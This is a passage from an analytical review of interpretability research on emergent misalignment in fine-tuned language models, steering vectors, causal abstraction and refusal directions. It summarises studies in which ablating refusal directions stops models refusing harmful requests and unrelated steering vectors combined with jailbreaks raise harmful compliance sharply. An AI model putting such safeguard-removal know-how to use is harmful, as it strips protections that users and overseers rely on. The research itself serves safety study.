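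The results for the logits are less favorable. When the perpendicular vector was as long as v, adding it moved Qwen's logits 85 to 105% as far as steering with v had, and Llama's 54 to 84% as far. A vector with Jw = 0 would not move them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector to v moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v is a bigger change, because the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times as long as either one. If the logits responded equally to every direction, we would expect a ratio of about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

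The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. Quite different vectors can get similar scores for a trait, but their effects on the output differ, and more detailed measurements could tell them apart. This weaker conclusion still means that showing a vector produces a behavior doesn't prove that the vector is how the model represents it. It also fits the earlier finding by Wang, Engels and colleagues that different random seeds led to dissimilar vectors with the same effect.

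### When a coarse description is accurate

If different internal changes lead to the same behavior, an explanation may or may not need to distinguish them. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, state the condition using a detailed model L, here the neural network, and a simple model H. A function τ translates states of L into states of H, ω translates interventions, and δ translates inputs. For every input b and every intervention i under consideration,

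τ(Lᵢ(b)) = H_ω(i)(δ(b))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

For the two-feature example, let the simple model H have a single variable S = a₁ + a₂, with the behavior occurring when S is at least 1. Both A and B have S = 1.2. Ablating v in either network gives S = 0, which matches setting S to 0 in H. Setting a₂ to 0 instead leaves S at 1.2 in A but lowers it to 0 in B. Since A and B are in the same state in H, no single intervention on S can give both results. H is therefore accurate for interventions along v but not for interventions on the separate features. A claim that one direction explains a behavior is incomplete unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

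Exact agreement between a real network and a simple model of it is rare, so researchers measure how often the two agree. They run the network on one input, replace part of an activation with its value from a run on another input, and check whether the output matches the simple model's prediction. Pîslar and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers. In the middle layers, the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers but not the third was only partly accurate. The hypothesis that it had added all three was perfectly accurate at every layer, even the early ones, where other tests showed that the numbers were still separate.

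The full-sum hypothesis does so well because it requires only that some part of the activation determines the answer, which is true from the start. A direction that means little more than "a misaligned answer is coming" could pass steering and ablation tests at many layers for the same reason. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between the strength of a hypothesis and its accuracy, since a more detailed hypothesis has more ways to be wrong. They handle it by using different simple models for different inputs and reporting how many inputs remain unexplained.

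Agreement with a simple model also doesn't prove that the network works that way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so they were hard to tell apart by behavior, but their internal representations differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing representations this way is better than steering for finding out whether two fine-tunes changed the same thing.

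### Neither too specific nor too general

Philosophers of causation have a related idea called proportionality, that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. In Stephen Yablo's standard example, a pigeon that pecks only at red things pecks at a scarlet chip. "The chip was scarlet" is too specific a cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other red, and "the chip was colored" is too general, because it would not have pecked at blue.

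The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* gives Yablo's definition of a proportional cause in terms of screening off. One factor screens off another if, once the first is present, the second makes no difference to the effect. A cause is proportional if it is both enough for its effect and required for it. It is enough if it screens off all more specific versions of itself, and required if no more general version screens it off. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one, being red is enough for the pecking, and being scarlet is not required.

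Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that the chip's scarlet color caused the pecking. Woodward's minimal condition for causation is that some intervention on the cause changes the effect, and changing the chip from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. The claim about red explains the pecking better because it more fully captures the conditions under which the pigeon pecks. A successful steering or ablation experiment shows that a direction meets the minimal condition, and so is a cause of the behavior, but it does not show that the direction is the right grain of explanation.

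In the two-feature example, the proportional cause of the behavior is that a₁ + a₂ is at least 1, which favors the coarse account and the direction v. The state (1.2, 0) is too specific, because any other state with a sum of at least 1 would also produce the behavior. The distance the activation moved, 1.2, is too general, because a move of that length along (1, −1) would leave the sum at zero.

The grain that proportionality favors depends on the effect being explained. The sum is 1.2 in both models, so it is too general to explain why removing B's direction fails to repair A. That explanation has to mention that A's increase was in a₁. Proportionality could therefore favor a single direction as the explanation of why misalignment rose and several features as the explanation of why a repair worked in one model but not another.

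Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that such criteria choose explanations that are either at too low a level or so general that they are almost empty. For example, being "in a state that produces misaligned answers" is necessary and sufficient for a model to give misaligned answers, but citing that state explains nothing, much like the full-sum hypothesis in GPT-2. Woodward agrees that earlier definitions of proportionality were inadequate, and insists that an explanation must show how the effect depends on the cause. A direction meets this requirement better than the empty description because a researcher can compute the score, change it and predict the result. It does so better still if the researcher can also predict how the direction affects other behaviors.

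### Steering that also changes refusal

A vector built for one trait can have a large effect on other behaviors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as self-awareness, openness and hallucination. They used these vectors to steer six chat models and measured how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests. Steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward self-awareness raised its compliance from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Across models and traits, the change in compliance ranged from a rise of 57 percentage points to a fall of 50.

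The cosine similarity between a vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the vector's side effect on compliance well. Under one type of jailbreak, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors reduced their average effect on compliance by only about 15 to 25% in those five models, so the overlap caused only a small part of the side effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves further directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

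In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) trained a different direction to remove from each vector. They optimized it to restore refusal of harmful requests while keeping the intended effect of steering and avoiding new refusals of harmless ones. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, with and without jailbreaks. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

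| Model | No steering | Original vector | Vector without the refusal direction | Vector without the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The edited vectors kept 88 to 113% of the intended effect on average, so much of the side effect was separable from the trait. But the two Qwen models ended up refusing more than they did without steering. If the edit had only removed a side effect, their refusal rates should have returned to the unsteered level. The training objective rewards extra refusal, so the learned direction may reflect more than what was wrong with the original vector.

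In emergent misalignment, a vector that makes a model give harmful answers may evoke a malicious persona, weaken refusal, or both. A researcher cannot tell which from the misalignment rate alone. They would also have to measure refusal and check whether the vector still causes misalignment after an edit that leaves refusal unchanged.

### What better interventions can rule out

The two-feature example shows what a single steering run and a single ablation can miss, but researchers who rely on interventions can reasonably reply that careful studies do more. These studies add matched controls, vary the strength of the intervention and intervene during training, and each of these steps rules out some alternative explanations.

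A random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Random vectors can change behavior too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model along a random direction lowered the rate of story events labeled social by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The chosen direction had much larger effects than the random one, raising the rate by 23.7 points more at the lower strength and, with its sign reversed, lowering it by 17.8 points more. But a single random direction is a limited control, because another might behave differently.

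Random controls, such as Nadaf's, are also easy to beat because ablating a random direction removes very little. Both v and (1, 0) would beat such a control in model A, so the comparison would not help decide between them. A harder control uses directions that matter to the model for other reasons. Vetter and colleagues came close to this by using random latents that had also shifted during fine-tuning. Given the side effects on refusal, vectors for unrelated traits would make good controls too.

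A researcher needs a control fine-tune, rather than a control vector, to show what the harmful data changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format but different answers. The controls produced almost no misalignment on average, so the harmful answers caused most of the effect. However, Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Part of that model's apparent misalignment may therefore come from training on code, whether or not the code is secure.

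The same design works for activations. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the direction from a Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code separated activations with 99.6% accuracy, while the direction from secure code performed at chance (50.0%). This ties the direction to the content of the training data but does not show that the direction is the whole change. Specificity needs its own test, because in the same experiments directions taken from one model family changed behavior in another, but not in a specific way.

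A dose-response curve like Nadaf's makes it less likely that an effect is an artifact of one steering strength or of the model breaking down. But a smooth curve doesn't identify the direction that training used. In the two-feature example, steering the original model along (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives identical curves, and steering along v gives the same curve with a different scale. The curve is more informative if the researcher marks the dose that fine-tuning produced. If the behavior appears only at five times that dose, the direction can cause the behavior but probably did not cause it in the fine-tuned model.

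Removing a direction throughout training is the strongest of these tests, because the model could still learn the behavior another way. Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout training, and misalignment did not form. This shows that the subspace was not just one of several equally available ways to learn misalignment, at least in that model and with that data. It doesn't show whether the subspace is needed for anything besides misalignment, or where in the weights the change occurs.

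Training-time removal cannot distinguish A from B either. If a researcher holds out v, the sum a₁ + a₂ stays at zero whatever training does to the two features, so neither fine-tune can produce the behavior. If the researcher holds out (1, 0) while training A, training might raise a₂ instead, if the data allows it. The behavior would then form even though an ordinary run would have used a₁. So if holding out a direction fails to prevent the behavior, that does not show that the direction played no part in the ordinary fine-tune.

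The most direct way to test whether a direction caused the behavior is to replace its score with the value it naturally takes in the other model on the same text. Haseeb and Tahir did the equivalent for attention heads, and Loos and Eberle for cached keys and values. Most experiments on persona directions have instead set the score to zero or added an amount the researcher chose.

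## Whether models misaligned by different data share one direction

A direction that works only in the model it came from is of limited use, because an auditor would have to misalign a model on each new dataset to find the relevant direction. If all harmful data moved models along the same direction, one measurement could detect emergent misalignment and one ablation could repair it.

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues presented evidence that models misaligned by different data share one direction. They computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models. According to Li and colleagues, directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. In Nadaf's account of their ablations, removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing that same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% of the misalignment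 in one case and 78% in another. Soligo and colleagues added that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

The training data was less varied than this suggests. It came from three datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each one, a user asks for advice in ordinary prose and gets a dangerous answer. All the models were also LoRA fine-tunes of the same released model. Later evidence for sharing, including Nadaf's sharing index of 0.90 and the three attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found, comes from the same three datasets.

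### Advice and code

Li and colleagues tested data outside this group. They extracted directions from fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared them at every layer. In one of their datasets, the assistant expresses unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as programming exercises.

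| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
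| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions from medical and financial advice agree about as well as in the 2025 work, but those from medical advice and insecure code do not agree at all. In Qwen, the direction for a harmless taste for bad music is closer to the medical advice direction than the direction from the same medical content written as code is. Some of what the advice models share may therefore come from answering in conversation rather than from harm. Directions from models trained on good advice would help to separate the two.

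Li and colleagues then tried cross-ablation on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction at the same layer raised it to 15.28%.

The ablation unexpectedly increased misalignment, and there are at least two possible explanations. If the medical model's activations have a negative score along the insecure-code direction v, ablation moves them toward v by setting that score to zero. With a score of −2, for instance, it adds 2v. In that case v would promote misalignment in both models, and the result would be evidence for a shared mechanism. If the score is positive, the ablation removed something that had been reducing the medical model's misalignment. The sign of the average score would help decide between these explanations,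 and steering the medical model along v would test the first one directly.

The experiment also used only one model, one pair of datasets and one layer, and the starting rate was low. No condition removed a random direction, so some of the increase could have come simply from disturbing that layer. In the Qwen model that Drake and Eberstadt trained on bad medical advice, ablating the insecure-code direction did not remove the misalignment either. So there is evidence from two model families that a direction from code does not repair a model trained on medical advice, but the threefold increase was seen only in Olmo.

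### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. Fine-tuning changes behavior most on prompts that the original model already represents much like the training prompts, and the effect fades with distance. If μ is the average activation over the training prompts and h is the activation at the last token of a new prompt, both taken from the original model, then

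distance = 1 − (h·μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

which is one minus their cosine similarity. They measured this distance for 822 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had kept only prompts that allow an evil answer, by checking that a small model gave one when told to be evil. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or one of the three kinds of bad advice, in 12 combinations, and had a judge model rate the evilness of each answer from 0 to 100.

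In all 12 combinations, answers were less evil the farther the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern appears with fine-tuning.

One advantage of this account is that researchers can calculate the distances before anyone misaligns a model. Distance also helps explain why a misaligned model answers some questions badly and others well, which an equal shift on every prompt does not explain by itself. The account fits the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that hidden misalignment reappears when prompts resemble the training requests. It also offers a reason for the convergence that Soligo and colleagues saw: the three advice datasets lie close together in the original model's activations, and far from insecure code, so training on any of the three should have similar effects.

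The account also predicts that the form of the data matters, even if its content stays the same. To test this, Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and they conclude that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format. The usual test questions are conversational, so they are closer to requests for advice than to programming tasks.

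However, the rewriting also changed some of the content. In the example of insecure code turned into advice, the original answer contains the flaw without comment, while the advice version dismisses the safer option as needless fuss. The advice version is therefore a clearer sign of a careless or malicious author, so an account based on personas would predict more misalignment from training on it.

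Zhang and colleagues provide independent support, using LoRA, whereas Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning. They used only the original model's activations on each question to predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be, and their predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. Prompts whose activations overlap more with those of the training prompts also shift in more similar ways during fine-tuning. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap explained an average of 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

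Distance is a less precise predictor than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages, which hides the differences between prompts at similar distances. They also reported the correlation at each model's best layer, although it was negative at many other layers too. In the advice datasets, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for an evil answer, so open-endedness may explain part of the correlation. They found no strong link between distance and open-endedness for insecure code, so open-endedness can't account for the whole pattern.

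### Models that are only told to be evil

If emergent misalignment were a complete switch to an evil character, a fine-tuned model should behave like a model told to be evil. Li and colleagues compared the two, along with a third version given eight examples of evil answers before each prompt. They used 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, this time including those that don't invite evil answers. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data.

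| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average evilness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gives a strong negative correlation in every model. The correlation for the instruction to be evil averages close to zero (−0.08) because large positive and negative correlations cancel out. In Olmo, the instruction gives as strong a negative correlation as fine-tuning does, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the two there.

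The prompted models never trained on insecure code, so there is also little reason to expect their behavior to depend on distance from it. For the models given eight examples, distance from those examples would have been a fairer measure. The comparison is good evidence against a character that takes over equally on every prompt, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because fine-tuning could teach a model to adopt a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training data.

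### A geometric argument for several kinds of misalignment

Hunter argues that misalignment has several independent mechanisms. The argument appeared in 2025 as a post on the forum LessWrong, and Hunter calls it a "late draft" that still needs work before publication. It compares six steering vectors from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fall into three clusters:

- Two models that separate groups trained on bad medical advice have a cosine similarity of 0.853.
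- Models trained on financial and sports advice have a similarity of 0.746.
- Models that Hunter trained on profane and on malicious answers have a similarity of 0.412.

Similarities between clusters are close to zero or negative. The average medical vector and the average of the profane and malicious vectors are 100.2° apart.

These angles do not show that the directions are independent. Random vectors in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The medical-advice and profanity vectors have a cosine of −0.235, which suggests that they are systematically opposed rather than unrelated. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and that layer varied slightly between models, which could lower some of the similarities. All the tests use the same six vectors, most of them from a single training run, so agreement between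 the tests adds little evidence.

The steering results also suggest that the directions are not independent. Vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57 to 64% effective at steering the advice models, while vectors from the advice models were only 12 to 15% effective at steering the profane and malicious models. Separate clusters at one layer could still activate a common mechanism in later layers. The post describes a dominant shared component in its introduction but denies that there is one in its conclusion.

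### Families of similar data

The simplest way to reconcile Soligo and colleagues with Li and colleagues is to suppose that misaligned models share one direction only when their training datasets are similar. The studies that find the most sharing mostly use the three advice datasets, and the clearest failures involve code. One measure from an experiment by Nadaf also fits. Nadaf trained models on mixtures of two kinds of bad data and compared them with models made by adding the weight changes from separate fine-tunes. Training on financial and sports advice together made misaligned answers more probable than adding the separate changes did, but the two pairs that included code showed no such gain. However, a judge rated 41% of the answers from the model trained on both code and financial advice as misaligned, compared with an average of 15% for models trained on one kind of data, so the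 two measures disagree about code.

The boundaries between families are harder to identify. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets, one of insecure code and five of bad medical, financial, sports, legal and security advice. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled. The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials. The other three always chose the aligned system, even though the legal and security models were among the most harmful of the six. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

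Legal and security advice are advice too, so format alone does not explain this division. The division also does not match the models' activations. For each model, Weckauff and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless answers. The directions for medical, financial and sports advice had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another, but the medical direction also had similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 with the legal and security directions. A classifier trained to recognize harmful answers in one model worked better than chance in every other model, including the one trained on insecure code. Some of this agreement may come from the shared starting model, which could already distinguish harmful from harmless text.

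Drake and Eberstadt's measurements fit the idea of an advice family least well. They compared directions after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Without this step, two vectors can look similar just because both have a large component along a direction in which activations vary a lot. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If activations vary three times as much along the first axis as along the second, whitening divides the first entries by three, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of zero.

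In their data, whitening reduced the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest remaining similarity was 0.27, between medical advice and insecure code, while medical and financial advice had only 0.12. Repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions whose similarities to each other were 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs does not explain the low values. But whitening may not explain all the agreement others found. Nadaf removed the component common to all the shifts before calculating the index of 0.90, and random LoRA additions scored only 0.11 on the same measure.

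### A shared part and a specific part

Low similarity between two directions does not mean that the models have nothing in common. Suppose the shifts in models A and B are s + a and s + b, where s is shared, a and b are specific to the data, all three are perpendicular, and a and b are equally long. The cosine similarity between the shifts is then

c = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²)

Ablating B's direction subtracts c(s + b) from A's shift, leaving (1 − c)s + a − cb. If only s causes misalignment, the ablation removes a fraction c of the cause. Most of the misalignment may disappear when c = 0.8, but the model may seem almost unaffected when c = 0.27, even though A and B are misaligned for the same reason.

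If each shift has a shared part and a part specific to its dataset, that could explain why cross-ablation works between some advice models but fails between code and medical advice in Qwen. It also fits OpenAI's finding that the toxic persona latent became more active across training domains while other latents depended on the dataset, and the overlap in Nadaf's untouched model between the persona subspace for code and those for medicine, finance and sports. But the similarity of −0.04 in Olmo fits only if the specific parts of the two shifts point in partly opposite directions and cancel the shared part's contribution.

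Li and colleagues' Olmo result may partly reflect full fine-tuning on code, as well as the difference between code and advice. They used full fine-tuning for both the medical and the insecure-code versions of Olmo. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen on insecure code, the model moved away from the persona direction under full fine-tuning but toward it under LoRA. The training method is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Drake and Eberstadt took their insecure-code direction from a LoRA model, and that direction still failed to repair the medical model.

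More informative tests would train several models on both kinds of data with both methods, using datasets that produce much more than 4.48% misalignment. They would also ablate the financial direction in the medical model. If this reduced misalignment and ablating the code direction did not, that single experiment would give causal evidence that the advice datasets form a family. Estimating the component shared by the directions from several datasets, then removing it from a model trained on another dataset, would test whether the families have a common cause.

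### One direction for each dataset

Li and colleagues reject a universal misalignment direction, but their explanation is just as coarse. Their distance depends only on the cosine between h and μ, so it gives each prompt a single number, the projection of h onto the direction of μ divided by the length of h. The direction of μ differs from a persona direction mainly in coming from the training prompts rather than from a contrast between good and bad answers.

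This distance stops working when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of eight standard questions by adding random tokens to the end, and also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Evilness varied widely between the versions with added tokens, but distance barely predicted the tokens' effect, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12 in three models.

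They then fitted a direction for each model to the evilness scores from the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts. If xᵢ is the original model's average activation over its answer to prompt i, and yᵢ is the fine-tuned model's evilness score on that prompt, the fitted direction v minimizes

average over i of ((xᵢ − μ)·v − yᵢ)² + α‖v‖²

Here μ is the average of the same kind of activation over the training data. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second, weighted by α, keeps v small so it does not fit noise. The predicted evilness of a new prompt is (x − μ)·v. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual evilness, with the misalignment direction of Soligo and colleagues for comparison.

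| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | 0.69 | 0.75 |
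| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction does better in every row, as one might expect, since Li and colleagues fitted it to evilness scores and computed the other from a contrast between answers. The correlations for paraphrases are still modest, and they acknowledge that the true relationship may not be linear. They used the fitted direction only for prediction, so it is unclear whether changing the score along it would change the model's behavior. Fitting the direction also requires evilness scores from a model already misaligned on the dataset in question, so an auditor would still have to misalign a model for each new dataset.

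## Whether refusal is governed by one direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues presented evidence that a single direction governs refusal. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction that, when removed, stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and, when added, made it refuse harmless ones.

Later studies have not overturned that result, but researchers have asked whether a model has other directions with the same effect, and whether one direction covers every kind of refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests, while a model can also decline a request because a key detail is missing or because the task is beyond its abilities.

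### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it so that adding it would cause refusals, and removing it would stop them without changing answers to harmless requests.

The last condition helps the search avoid side effects that removing an average difference can cause. When Arditi and colleagues removed their direction, the models kept most of their abilities but scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. With optimized directions, the drop was 40% smaller on average across seven models. Removing the average difference therefore also removes something unrelated to refusal.

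Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, a cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ at least zero and not all of them zero

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The coefficients cannot be negative, because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would weaken refusal. In every model tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. They checked each cone by randomly sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions controlled refusal poorly, especially in smaller models.

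A five-dimensional cone could still reflect a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers. Suppose an activation has a score of 2 along each of two perpendicular directions, r and v. If the next layer reads the score along r and adds half of it along v, the score along v rises to 3. If a researcher ablates r first, it stays at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction between the average difference and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that at every layer

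cos(h, r) = cos(h with v ablated, r)

cos(h, v) = cos(h with r ablated, v)

Here the ablation also applies at all earlier layers. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition, both with one another and with the average difference. Each new direction had a weaker effect than those before it, but removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. Removing several average differences from different layers gave no such gain. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism can control refusal. Having more than one mechanism would also help explain why removing the refusal direction from unrelated steering vectors undid so little of their effect on refusal.

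It is less clear whether the model normally uses all these mechanisms, since optimization can settle on any direction that works. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimized text can lower a model's score along one of the independent directions, but this does not show that ordinary requests vary along it. They also trained every direction toward the same target answers, which they had produced using the average difference. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

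### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, started instead from the reasons for refusing. They used four public benchmarks to define 11 categories of refusal. Some concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others have little to do with harm, such as requests that treat the model as a person, require abilities it lacks, leave out needed information or have no definite answer.

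Each category's direction was the average activation on 32 prompts that the model should decline minus the average on 32 harmless prompts. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so 32 prompts are enough for a stable estimate. Directions for different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, but the similarity was 0.92 between crime and hate speech and 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

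A cosine near 0.5 between two refusal directions could arise even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing special in common, because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as their starting point. Suppose the averages for incomplete requests, hateful requests and harmless prompts are all equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions are the sides that meet at the harmless corner. The angle between those sides is 60°, which has a cosine of 0.5.

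The category that Joad and colleagues call over-refusal, and describe as the mistaken refusal of harmless prompts, also needs a different name. According to their appendix, the prompts to be declined are the ones that the benchmark labels unsafe. It may therefore be another safety category, which would explain why its direction has a similarity of 0.72 to the direction for crime.

### Steering toward refusal

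Joad and colleagues next steered three chat models along each direction. Their test set had 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, steering along any of the directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups. The results were much the same in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

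Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control, and that increasing its strength makes the model refuse more of everything. Their main comparison is a weak test of this, because differences between the directions can't show when the model refuses nearly everything. They acknowledge in an appendix that the near-identical behavior is the "high-strength limit" of curves that differ at moderate strength. At one intermediate strength in Gemma, the model refused between 91 and 99% of the requests it should decline, whichever direction was used, but its refusal of harmless requests ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction.

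A single control could produce differences in speed. If every direction contains some of a common refusal component, those with more of it will reach the same point with weaker steering. A difference in selectivity would be harder to explain with a single control, and the results for weak steering in Llama suggest one. With the direction for inappropriate topics, the model refused 60% of the requests it should decline and 30% of the harmless ones, compared with 46% and 30% with the direction for incomplete requests. The gap is only 14 requests, but it means the trade-off was not quite the same for every direction.

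The reasons given for refusing also varied with the steering direction. For each direction, a language model classified 25 refusals of harmful requests by the reason given. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests, every refusal cited the model's own limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% cited an unclear request. The safety directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where steering along the direction for treating the model as a person produced safety reasons more often than any other kind.

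The categories differ in subject matter as well as in the reason for refusing, so Joad and colleagues tried to separate the two. They rewrote the prompts used to build a direction, keeping the topic but inviting another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma with it. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety had small effects of the intended kind, and two other rewrites had none. The directions therefore carry some information about the reason for a refusal, apart from its topic.

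### A shared core of latents

To find out why the directions act so similarly, Joad and colleagues turned to SAEs. In each category, they scored every latent j by

Δⱼ = (share of refused requests on which j is active) − (share of answered requests on which j is active)

For each of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues then listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents out of 16,384 at each of three layers in Gemma. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents were on all 11 lists, or about three quarters of the roughly 1,170 to 1,230 that appeared on any list. The shared core is therefore larger than the tail of latents that belong to particular styles or subjects, although they describe the core as small and the tail as longer.

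Even that figure may overstate how much the categories share. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports about 91 active latents per token in a Gemma SAE of the same size. A list of 1,000 is long by comparison, and many of its entries may barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones.

The ten highest-scoring latents in each category are more relevant because Joad and colleagues tested them causally. Steering Gemma with the average of these latents' directions raised refusal much as the original directions had, while random latents had a far weaker effect. The results in Llama were less orderly. Steering with the crime latents made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of requests it should decline, so these latents did not control refusal cleanly.

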